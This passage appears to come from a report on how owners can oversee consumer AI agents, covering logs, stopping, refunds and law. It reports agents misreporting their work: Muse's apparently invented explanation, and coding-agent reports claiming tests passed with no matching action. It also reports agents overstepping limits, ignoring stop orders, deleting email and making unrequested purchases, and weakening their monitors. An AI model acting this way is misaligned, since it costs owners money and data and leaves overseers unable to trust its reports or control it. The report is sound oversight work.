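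Owners would probably put in less effort, though. The participants had set aside an hour, knew that someone was observing them and, in the later studies, only had to decide whether each answer was right. At least half of the answers they saw were wrong, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Even with the new interface, they took almost four minutes per answer in the third study. An owner whose agent completed 30 such tasks a week would need nearly two hours to check them all with the same care, and could have done some of them faster herself.

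## Agents' own explanations of what they did

Most owners will probably ask their agent what it did and why, because that takes seconds and reading a record of its steps takes minutes. A columnist asked Muse in September 2026, after it showed that it had information about his private messages, and its answer was probably untrue.

### How did Muse know about the messages?

Jason Aten, who writes for Inc. magazine, was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column, offered to do the research, and flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this, and he remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

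When Aten asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history," and added that it hadn't been reading his texts. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this exchange from The Verge. Reece, a software developer, thinks Muse made this explanation up and tried to find out what could have happened instead.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that Muse can read a Mac's messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access, which gives an app access to almost everything on the computer, and Muse's own connector for the Messages app. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute, reports his statement.

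Reece tested part of this claim by adding code to one of his own Mac apps to try to open the Messages database. The operating system blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that already had Full Disk Access, and the Mac showed a permission request that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, but he says it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong.

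An agent can also read messages without opening the database. In November, Reuters worked with staff at Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could reach Signal messages. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Muse read them on a Mac by using the computer's screenshot and accessibility tools, which exist to help people with disabilities. It had received those permissions during setup and did not go through Meta's connectors. The test shows how someone could refuse a connector and still have an agent that reads private messages. It does not establish what happened to Aten, because the testers had asked Muse to read the messages and the app was Signal.

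### Where an agent's reasons come from

When an owner asks an agent why it did something, there is usually no stored reason for it to look up, though people tend to assume there is. A language model chooses an action by carrying out a vast number of calculations that produce a command. The software saves the command but normally discards the calculations. When the owner later asks about the action, the model receives the text of the conversation, perhaps with some of the commands and their results, and writes a reply that fits what it received.

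The reply can still be right. If the text includes a supermarket page that lists the usual coffee as out of stock, the model can correctly give that as the reason for buying another brand, as could anyone else who read the page. If the relevant text is missing, the model can still write an answer, because its training text is full of questions followed by reasons. Well-trained models sometimes say they don't know, but the owner can't rely on that.

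"I saw the notification previews" is a plausible answer to Aten's question, whether or not it is true, because apps on some phones do read notifications. It also made Muse's behavior sound less intrusive than reading his messages.

An owner cannot reliably test an explanation by pressing the agent for a better one. The owner's objection becomes part of the text the model responds to, which makes an apology or a new explanation more likely. The agent may therefore withdraw a correct reason because the owner sounded doubtful, or replace one made-up reason with another. Muse's admission to Robb that it had never asked for consent was believable because the messages and permission settings supported it. Without that support, the admission would have been weak evidence.

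Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning could be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the action. But it may leave out what actually determined the action. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments about the question, almost never mentioning the pattern. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but the models it tested are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in current agents.

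A developer could test a shopping agent's explanation the same way. Suppose the agent says it chose the larger bag of coffee because it cost less per ounce. The developer could repeat the order in a test shop where the smaller bag costs less per ounce. If the agent still buys the larger one, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. An owner can't run such a test on a past grocery order.

Owners may not see an agent's full reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined coding sessions and found that only 11.5% included any reasoning. The typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the software had stored short summaries instead of the original text.

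### Real data or an invention?

Meta's employees had similar trouble working out where Muse's messages came from. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behavior. One employee was using Muse for weather and tide information for fishing when it told him the balances of accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab, down to the cent. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed.

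Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that the company had already dealt with them. Paul could not establish whether the balances were real. Their precision isn't evidence that they were, because a language model can make up $2,722.58 as easily as "about $3,000".

In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage people between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). These messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety. Working this out required knowledge of Muse's hidden instructions and of complaints from many users. The fisherman had neither, and his Muse had no access to the other users' complaints.

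Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister on Signal. The reminder looked as strange as the bank balances, but the message was real. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and the Reuters tests confirmed that it could get the text of Signal messages that way. Muse had apparently made up the explanation it gave Aten, but the same explanation would have been correct for this employee's phone.

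These cases call for different responses. The employee with the Signal reminder could withdraw a permission. If the bank balances were invented, she and her colleagues had nothing to withdraw, and if they belonged to another customer, Meta had a serious leak to fix. A record of everything Muse had read would have included the Signal notification but no bank page or message containing the balances. That would have suggested that the balances were either invented or the result of a mix-up on Meta's servers, and only Meta could have checked which.

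### Final reports compared with recorded actions

An agent usually reports its work to its owner in a message when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with records of what the agents had done, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. Other software had recorded the sessions' 355,942 tool calls as they happened.

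The researchers used a language model to split each session's final message into separate claims, such as "I updated the settings file". They then looked for a recorded action that matched each claim, first with simple rules about file names and commands and then, where the rules failed, with the model. Their main measure was omission:

omission = 1 − (recorded actions that a claim matches ÷ all recorded actions)

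On average, the final message left out 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work, so an owner can't judge whether a task went badly by how much the report leaves out.

These figures sound worse than they are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical final message made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so even four accurate claims could cover only about 7% of 59 actions. The measure also gives opening a file the same weight as permanently deleting one, although a good report would mention only the deletion. Some sessions probably also contained several requests, and the final message may have covered only the last one.

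A second measure has the same limitation. The researchers gave a model only the final message and asked it to list the kinds of action the message implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. They scored each list against the record using F1, which combines how much of the list is right with how much of the record it covers. The average was 0.20 out of 1. But an entirely correct list of six actions would score only 0.18 against a record of 59, so the result mostly confirms that final messages are short.

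The false claims are more worrying than the omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that the simple rules could not match, and found a supporting action for only 36. They had chosen the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, so it shows what kinds of mismatch occur but does not give the error rate for claims in general.

| What the agent reported | What the record contained |
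|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through test files, but no test run |
| Changes sent to the shared copy of the project | Edits and a status check, but nothing sent |
| A new proposal for changes created | Only commands that inspected existing work |
| A review comment posted | One command that posted the comment |

The first three claims were unsupported and the last was supported. In the unsupported cases, the agents typically reported an outcome without taking any action that would have produced it. In other cases, they gave a count, such as 39 modified files, that could not be confirmed from the record. Some of these statements may still have been true, for instance if the developer had run the tests separately, but the agent had no recorded basis for them.

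A household agent could do the same by reporting "Your refund is on its way" after filling in the form but not submitting it. The owner would have no reason to doubt this until the money failed to arrive, and by then the deadline for returns might have passed. About a third of the claims in the study concerned outcomes, which are often what an owner most wants to know.

### Reports that resemble the plan

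Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suspected that when an agent departs from its plan, its final report describes what it meant to do instead of what it did. They tested this on 2,327 sessions with a plan, a record and a report, after sorting the contents of all three into six broad types of action. Their score, which they call repair, works like this:

repair = share of the report's steps that appear, in order, in the plan − share that appear, in order, in the record

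Suppose an agent plans to read the returns policy, fill in a refund form and submit it. It reads the policy and fills in the form, but then stops. It reports that it filled in the form and submitted it. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the record of its actions, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the record.

The median score was zero, and 38.7% of the sessions scored above zero, so reports did not generally follow the plan at the expense of the facts. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimated score was 0.77 higher when an agent followed none of its plan than when it followed all of it.

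Part of that increase comes from the formula itself. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, any step the report shares with the plan is also in the record. The more telling result is that in the sessions with the greatest departures, reports typically resembled the plan more than the record. This can mislead an owner who approved the plan, because a report that matches it will seem to confirm that everything went as agreed.

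Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and doing so did not make developers more likely to change the work later. Changing a plan is often a sensible response to what the agent finds, such as trying another restaurant when the first is full. The owner needs the agent's report to mention the change, whether or not it was a good idea.

All of these sessions involved programming. The researchers wanted to repeat the study on other kinds of work, but one otherwise suitable collection recorded the agents' clicks without their messages. How often shopping or email agents make unsupported claims is therefore unknown.

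### What OpenClaw's users write about

The AI agent OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January and April 2026. A language model picked out the ones in which people described their own use and labeled them by what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent was involved and whether it had met the person's needs. The analysis covered 73,093 posts.

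In their writing, people were usually satisfied with what the agent had delivered but mostly dissatisfied with supervising it. They also linked what they cared about unusually often to the conditions around the agent's work, such as its running costs, access to files and accounts, logs, permission requests and installation. They did not link it unusually often to the model that produced the agent's output.

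Satisfaction was lowest for tracking costs and other resources, where only 35.3% of posts described a need as met. OpenClaw can run up charges while its owner is away because each step may use a paid AI service. The agent's own description of a task cannot replace a meter that counts those charges.

Reddit users who post about installing an agent are more technical than most owners and may be more likely to write when something annoys them. The labels also have errors. On a sample of 400 posts, the model agreed with human coders at least 90% of the time, but it was less reliable on rare categories. The researchers had also used those posts to develop the labels. The percentages describe posts, so they don't measure how many owners were dissatisfied. But even people who managed to install OpenClaw found supervising it harder than getting useful work from it.

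### Records that the agent does not write

In a system record, software other than the model logs each of the agent's actions as it happens. The record might come from the program that carries out the agent's commands, the phone's operating system, or a shop or bank. The model doesn't write the record, so an explanation it invents can't change what was logged.

A short entry recording how Muse had obtained the messages would have been more useful to Aten than any answer Muse could give. Each possible way of getting them would have left a different entry and called for a different change.

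| Route | What a record could show | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages database | "Muse opened Messages through its connector" | Turn off the connector or Full Disk Access |
| Screen | "Muse took a screenshot while Messages was open" | Withdraw permission to capture the screen |
| Notifications | "Muse read a notification from Messages" | Withdraw access to notifications |

The log entry has to come from software that covers the route the agent used. A log kept by Meta's connectors would have missed the Signal messages in the Reuters tests, because Muse did not use a connector. Apple and Google are better placed to keep such a log because their operating systems control access to files, notifications and the screen. Apple's App Privacy Report already does something similar for ordinary iPhone apps.

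Apple has focused on permissions. In October, it announced that apps would get Full Disk Access only after "very explicit user action", according to *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026). The company said that some developers were using the permission without people's full knowledge and understanding, and that AI agents would add to the risk. In November, it changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents do with their data. This should prevent some surprises, but an owner who grants access would still need a record to find out how the agent used it.

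Records that don't come from the agent's developer are also useful when people distrust that company. Reece believes no amount of technical evidence from Meta would reassure the public, because of the company's history of privacy violations. People who distrust Meta may still believe a supermarket receipt or a bank statement.

An agent with broad access to files on the owner's computer could also delete or alter a log of its actions stored there, by mistake or because the log got in the way of a task. Paul notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their agents weakened systems meant to monitor them. The log would be safer if the agent could add to it but not edit it, or if it were stored on another device.

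Even a complete record can't explain an agent's choices. It can show that the usual coffee was out of stock and that the agent then opened three other products and bought one, but not why it preferred that one. But a record can often show what triggered the agent, such as a scheduled task, a new email or one of the developer's built-in prompts. If the fisherman's feed had shown "Muse started this message without a request or new information", he would have had good reason to doubt the bank balances.

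### Having a second model write the summary

The studies of traces suggest that few owners will read a raw record. A developer could have a second model read it and write a summary. This model would not have to guess what the agent did, but it could still misread the record or trust the agent too much.

The validation tests in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study give some idea of the risk of having a model judge whether recorded actions support agents' claims. The model agreed with the human verdict on only 55 of the 99 claims, barely better than chance. Most of its errors favored the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. The researchers therefore refused to draw conclusions from its verdicts.

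The same model did better at listing the steps that agents said they intended to take, but 33 of the 171 steps it listed were not in the text. It had inferred some of these from an agent's description of a fix. Errors like these in a summary could lead an owner to think her agent planned to cancel a booking when the agent had only mentioned that cancellation was possible.

The judge was a small model from 2025, from the same family as most of the agents it was judging, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. Language models are known to favor their own output, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test whether this caused the judge's leniency. They had planned to compare the judge with a model from another family but did not. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer can't assume that a second model's judgments are independent just because it is a separate program.

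| | Accuracy | Readability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Can invent actions, outcomes and reasons | Short and clear, and can answer questions | Can repeat private data in the chat |
| System record | Reliable for the actions it covers, but gives no reasons | Poor for most owners | May keep copies of messages, screens and account details |
| Summary by a second model | Depends on the record and on the model's reading of it | Can be as clear as a self-report | Another model, and perhaps another company, reads the record |

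A full record can reduce other people's privacy as well as the owner's. If Muse reads a Signal message and the software stores a screenshot, the sister's words are kept in a place she did not choose, perhaps after she has deleted the original. Apple raised the same concern about communication apps when it announced its changes. For most purposes, the record could keep only the app, the time and the permission used. The entry "Muse read one Signal notification at 2:03 pm" would have explained the reminder without storing what the sister wrote. Purchases need more detail, because the owner may have to show what she ordered and what she paid.

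A second model can also write its summary from only part of the record. For the grocery order, it needs the owner's instruction, the items and the checkout total, but not the other emails in her inbox. It should not see the agent's own comments, for the same reason that auto mode hides them from its classifier. Its summary might read "Paid $154. You set a limit of $150", with the supermarket's confirmation attached to the amount.

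Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should mark reported outcomes when the record contains no action that verified them. This could work even if the agent writes the summary. For example, "Your refund is on its way" would appear with a note that the software found no submitted request. Simple rules could do some of this checking without a second model, since a payment or a sent email leaves a recognizable command. Rules settled 45% of the claims in the study, and they would probably do better with purchases and bookings, which usually produce a confirmation number.

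The agent's answers would still help owners find relevant entries. An owner who asks "Did you change anything about Friday's delivery?" may find the right one much faster than by scrolling. The software could show that entry beside the answer, or show a notice if it finds none.

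## Stopping, undoing and disputing an agent's action

Records and alerts can help an owner notice and understand what her agent is doing, but she also needs a way to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone.

Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison reproduces her post and describes her screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, in different words, but it kept issuing commands, including one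 to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She finally ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there.

Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails. Axios later wrote that she lost files from her Mac, but her own post is about email. The emails may have been recoverable, because the commands in the screenshot refer to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps messages for 30 days.

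### How the instruction disappeared

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the owner's messages and everything the agent has read, including emails. When it fills up, the software replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which shrinks the file by discarding detail. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox but not the condition attached to it.

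This explains why weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem. Suppose the window holds 150,000 words and each email adds 300. A test inbox of 100 emails would fill a fifth of the window, and the instruction would stay in it word for word. A real inbox of 5,000 emails would fill the window about ten times over, and each compaction could drop the instruction.

Afterwards, the agent told Yue she had a right to be upset and saved her request as a permanent rule in its memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, so the rule is safer there than in the chat. But the model can still fail to apply the rule, and read-only access to her email would have protected the inbox even if it did.

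### A way to stop the agent without asking it

Yue's three orders to stop were messages to the agent, so they depended on the software passing them on and the model following them. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters on the incident told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her messages was just that word. If the commenters were right, she needed to know the exact command at a moment when she was unlikely to look it up.

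A stop button should instead act on the program that runs the agent's loop, so that the model gets no further turns and its commands no longer run. This matters even more for Muse and dots than for OpenClaw, because they run on a company's servers and the owner can't stop them by shutting down her own computer. She may also be able to cut off an agent by withdrawing its access in her email account's settings, if she knows where to find them. Disconnecting the account in the agent's own app may be less reliable. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a TechCrunch report that an assistant called Instinct sent one tester a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account.

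Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. For example, an agent changing a hotel booking may have canceled the old room but not reserved the new one. After a stop, the software should therefore list which steps the agent has finished and which remain.

### Drafts, waiting periods, bins and caps

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend that developers classify the effects of each kind of action in advance as reversible, pausable, compensable or irreversible. An owner can reverse a change to a calendar, pause an email that hasn't gone out yet and get compensation for some bad purchases, but she can do none of these once a stranger has read her address. Shi and DiFranzo think actions that are harder to repair need more checking beforehand.

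| Action | What the owner can do afterwards | A suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Move an email to the trash | Restore it until the trash empties | Let the agent fill the trash but not empty it |
| Send an email | Apologize or correct it | A draft or a waiting period |
| Buy a shirt | Return it, perhaps paying postage | Approval and a spending cap |
| Book a table with a cancellation fee | Go to dinner or pay the fee | Show the fee before booking |
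| Give out a home address | Nothing | Ask each time |

When an agent prepares a draft, it does nearly all the work and leaves the last step to the owner. Drafts suit email well because reading a message takes much less time than writing one. But an owner who gets many drafts can start sending them as automatically as clicking "Approve".

A waiting period lets an agent's action go ahead unless the owner objects in time. Gmail's "Undo Send" works this way, holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. That is long enough for someone who has just noticed her own typing error, but an agent's owner may not know there is a message to stop. If she gets grouped notices at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, an email that the agent finishes at 9:05 pm would have to wait almost 12 hours for her to see it first. That delay would be fine for a thank-you note but not for a reply about the last available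 appointment.

A recycle bin preserves what the agent deletes only if the agent can't empty it. If the bin erases items automatically, it should keep the agent's deletions for longer than the owner usually goes without checking, so that she can still restore them when she notices.

A spending cap limits the damage without reversing any of it:

largest possible loss = cap per period × number of periods before the owner notices

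With a cap of $60 a day, an owner who checks once a week could lose $420 between checks. A cap of $60 per purchase does not limit the total, because the agent could make ten purchases in an hour, so owners also need a cap on total spending. Neither cap prevents cheap purchases that nobody asked for.

### An agent buys a shirt it was told only to find

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hypothetical dispute. A woman tells her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. She challenges the charge. Three companies have accurate records of what happened:

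| Company | What its records contain | What it can't establish from them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Her instruction not to buy | What the shop and the payment service accepted as permission |
| The shop | An order placed through her account | What she had told the agent |
| The bank or payment service | A charge from the shop | What she had told the agent, and perhaps what she bought |

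The shop accepted the order because the agent had valid access. When an owner connects an agent to a shop, the shop's system typically issues an access token, a piece of data that lets the agent use the owner's account without her password. She may have approved this access weeks before the order. The token shows that the agent may use the account and check out, but the instruction for this errand stays with the agent's provider.

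The provider could compare its record of her instruction with the time of the order. This would often convince a reasonable person, but it would not settle the matter, because the shop cannot check that the record is complete. She might have changed her mind in a later message, or had another task running that allowed the agent to buy clothes. The provider may also have a reason to interpret the conversation in its own favor, because otherwise it would have to admit that its agent disobeyed her.

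A similar case has already happened. Vogel cites a Forbes report that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee and, unlike the shirt's buyer, nothing to send back.

### What a signed mandate would prove

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy. The signer's software uses a secret key to produce a code from the mandate's text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the text since.

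Luitel describes how this could work for the shirt. The provider turns the owner's request into limits that other companies' software can apply. The agent may search for 15 minutes, but it may not buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The owner approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs them. Every request the agent makes includes a reference number for the task, so all three companies can find the task in their records. At checkout, the shop compares the order with the signed limits and refuses the sale. The owner gets a short receipt stating that the agent tried to check out and that the shop blocked the purchase because she had not authorized buying.

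According to Luitel, the records from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can show the limits a user approved and what information each participant saw. AP2 doesn't determine who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

If the shop sold the shirt despite the mandate, the owner could prove that the order exceeded the limits she had approved. A mandate of "no more than $150 including delivery" would have stopped the $154 weekly grocery order. But a signature can't show that she understood the limits. If Robb had signed a mandate for "Allow Always", it would have been strong evidence against him. The owner also needs to approve the mandate in a way the agent can't, such as with a fingerprint on her phone. If the agent can use the secret key, the signature doesn't show that she approved anything.

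Mandates would help most if shops refused to sell to agents without one, but a shop may not know that its customer is an agent. PPC Land reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three ways to check out. Two exchange data directly with a shop's or payment company's system. The third operates an ordinary web page and types in the card details as a person would, so the shop has no obvious reason to ask for a mandate.

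### Why lending access weakens a claim against the bank

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E protect people from unauthorized debit card payments and bank transfers. How much a customer can lose depends on how quickly she reports the problem.

| When she reports it | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or access code is lost or stolen | $50 |
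| Later than that, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Also any later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented |

The bank generally has ten business days to investigate. If it provisionally returns the money, it can take up to 45 days, and longer in some cases.

These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers, which Regulation E defines as those made by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and without benefit to her. The definition excludes transfers by a person she gave her card or access code to, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, a customer who lends her card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than she allowed.

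An agent's owner is in much the same position, although the regulation was not written with software in mind. A bank could argue that she gave the agent's provider access, as she might give a relative her card, or that the agent is her tool and she made the payment herself. She would probably lose under either argument. Her case would be better if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because she never gave the criminal access, but the bank might see the same login either way. She can protect herself against further payments by telling the bank directly that the agent no longer has permission.

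The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But a charge counts as authorized even if the person using the card only appeared to have permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 in fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company responsible because the fuel sellers had reason to believe he could use the card. A shop that receives an order from a customer's own account could make a similar argument.

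The owner may do better by refusing the parcel than by trying to prove what she told the agent. The credit card rules also let her dispute a charge for goods she did not accept, if she does so in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

Sixty days may not be enough for problems that nobody notices at the time. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. These were not household purchases, which appear on a statement, but an owner who relies on her agent to read her statements could easily miss the deadline.

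### Canceling the purchase itself

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake she makes while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", such as typing 100 instead of 10 at a shop's automated checkout. The right applies only if the checkout gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the mistake, she must promptly tell the shop and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not already have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

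The rule fits the shirt order poorly because it refers to an error by the individual, and here her own agent made the error. She could argue that the agent's errors count as hers, since its orders count as hers. Even then, most shops show the order on a final page before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct it. An agent can click through that page without its owner seeing it. Under section 14 of the same law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. If section 10 doesn't apply, the owner has to rely on the general law of mistake, which tends to favor a shop that had no reason to suspect a mistake.

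Buyers in the European Union and the United Kingdom usually have a simpler remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Nobody has to establish what the agent was told to do. Since June 19, 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide a clearly labeled function for canceling these purchases. The buyer may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover perishable food, hotel rooms for particular dates or purchases from private sellers, so it wouldn't help with groceries or most travel.

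European payment law also protects customers somewhat better. A customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, and she normally bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK. A bank's record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorized the payment. But these rules still depend on whether she consented, and the cap does not apply if she was grossly negligent with her security details. It is uncertain how the rules apply to an agent that she deliberately connected to her account.

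A company can also offer more protection than the law requires. Eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link, Stripe's payment service, are covered for damage, loss and price drops, and come with free returns and a return guarantee. PPC Land found that Link's help page lists limits of £250 per claim for free returns, £500 each for damage or loss and for price drops, and £1,000 for refunds. These amounts are in pounds, but Muse launched in the United States, so American owners may have different terms.

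Free returns would solve most of the problem with the shirt, whoever was at fault. But none of the four kinds of coverage is for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so it is unclear whether they would pay Yeh's cancellation fee. Link also creates a new card number for each purchase, which hides the owner's real card details from the shop but can't show whether she wanted the item.

### The AI AGENT Act

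A bill in the US Senate would give owners a right to some of the evidence they need. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

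The bill would let people appoint registered agents to act for them on large online platforms. The June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines these as platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It would require an agent to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request, except for records the user had told it to delete. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the introduced bill as requiring real-time auditable records.

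The draft also forbids an agent from acting against "the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", and no contract or terms of service could waive this duty. An agent that bought a shirt after being told not to would clearly violate it. Robb could also have argued that he reasonably expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer, whatever the button allowed. Users could complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which could fine the provider or remove its registration.

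Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't allocate losses among the customer, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider, or determine when an agent can legally bind its user. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require records linking the instruction to the order and the charge. The bill does direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving delegated authority and keeping auditable records. But the institute's project on agent identity starts with agents that work inside organizations and leaves consumer agents for later.

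Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. But the owner still has to show that the provider did something wrong and that she suffered a loss.

### Who approved the action, and who can object?

Builders of agents publish much more about what the agents can do than about how anyone can challenge the agents' actions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly described various safeguards.

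| What the document described | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| The limits of its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Recovery or undo | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The rows for pauses and recovery each total 62, not 63, because Shi and DiFranzo judged each safeguard irrelevant to one document. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from work on AI design in general rather than from a document about an agent.

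These counts don't measure how many products lack a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of a representative sample, and one person did the main coding. A research paper about how well an agent uses a browser is also unlikely to discuss refunds. The 17 other sources followed the same pattern, though, with nine clear descriptions of monitoring, none of recovery and one of a way to challenge an action.

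The review also found that 30 documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user but rarely gave those people a way to object. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving every consequential action an identifier. Anyone affected could use it to find the responsible company and request a review, without seeing the owner's private instructions. The man who came to buy Robb's keyboard could then have reported the false replies to Meta, if the messages also identified Muse as the sender.

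## Oversight when the agent can do more than its owner can check

An owner can stop or dispute an action only if she can tell that something is wrong. She can usually tell when her agent orders the wrong groceries. But suppose she asks it for cheaper home insurance, and it reads 40 policies, compares their exclusions and switches her to one that costs $200 less. To check that choice, she would have to learn how insurers define water damage and then read much of the same material herself.

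Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that lack of time is not the only problem for people in her position, since supervising an agent gradually makes a person worse at supervising it. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

### How supervision could wear down the supervisor

According to this argument, agents need human supervision because they are designed to work without step-by-step instructions, so developers can't list and test every possible sequence of actions before release. Someone has to judge the actions as they happen, and companies mostly leave this to the user. She has to approve steps, check results and foresee side effects while trying to get something done, and the agent produces information faster than she can read it.

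Mitchell and colleagues then cite Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the state of the work. She therefore tends to be less prepared when she has to deal with the rare failures that the machine can't handle, which demand the most skill.

They argue that the same pattern appears in research on AI. Studies have linked extended use of automated systems to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. Someone who learns a task with an AI's help may never acquire the skill.

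In the last step, careless approvals can feed back into training. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and often judge released agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next careless approval more likely.

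Some of these steps have better support than others. Bainbridge wrote about trained operators who lost their skills, whereas most owners never knew how to compare insurance policies and so have little of that skill to lose. They are more likely to lose everyday knowledge. After a year of letting an agent shop, an owner may no longer know what coffee normally costs and may not notice a bad price. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not show it operating in a released product.

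### Developers who could read the code

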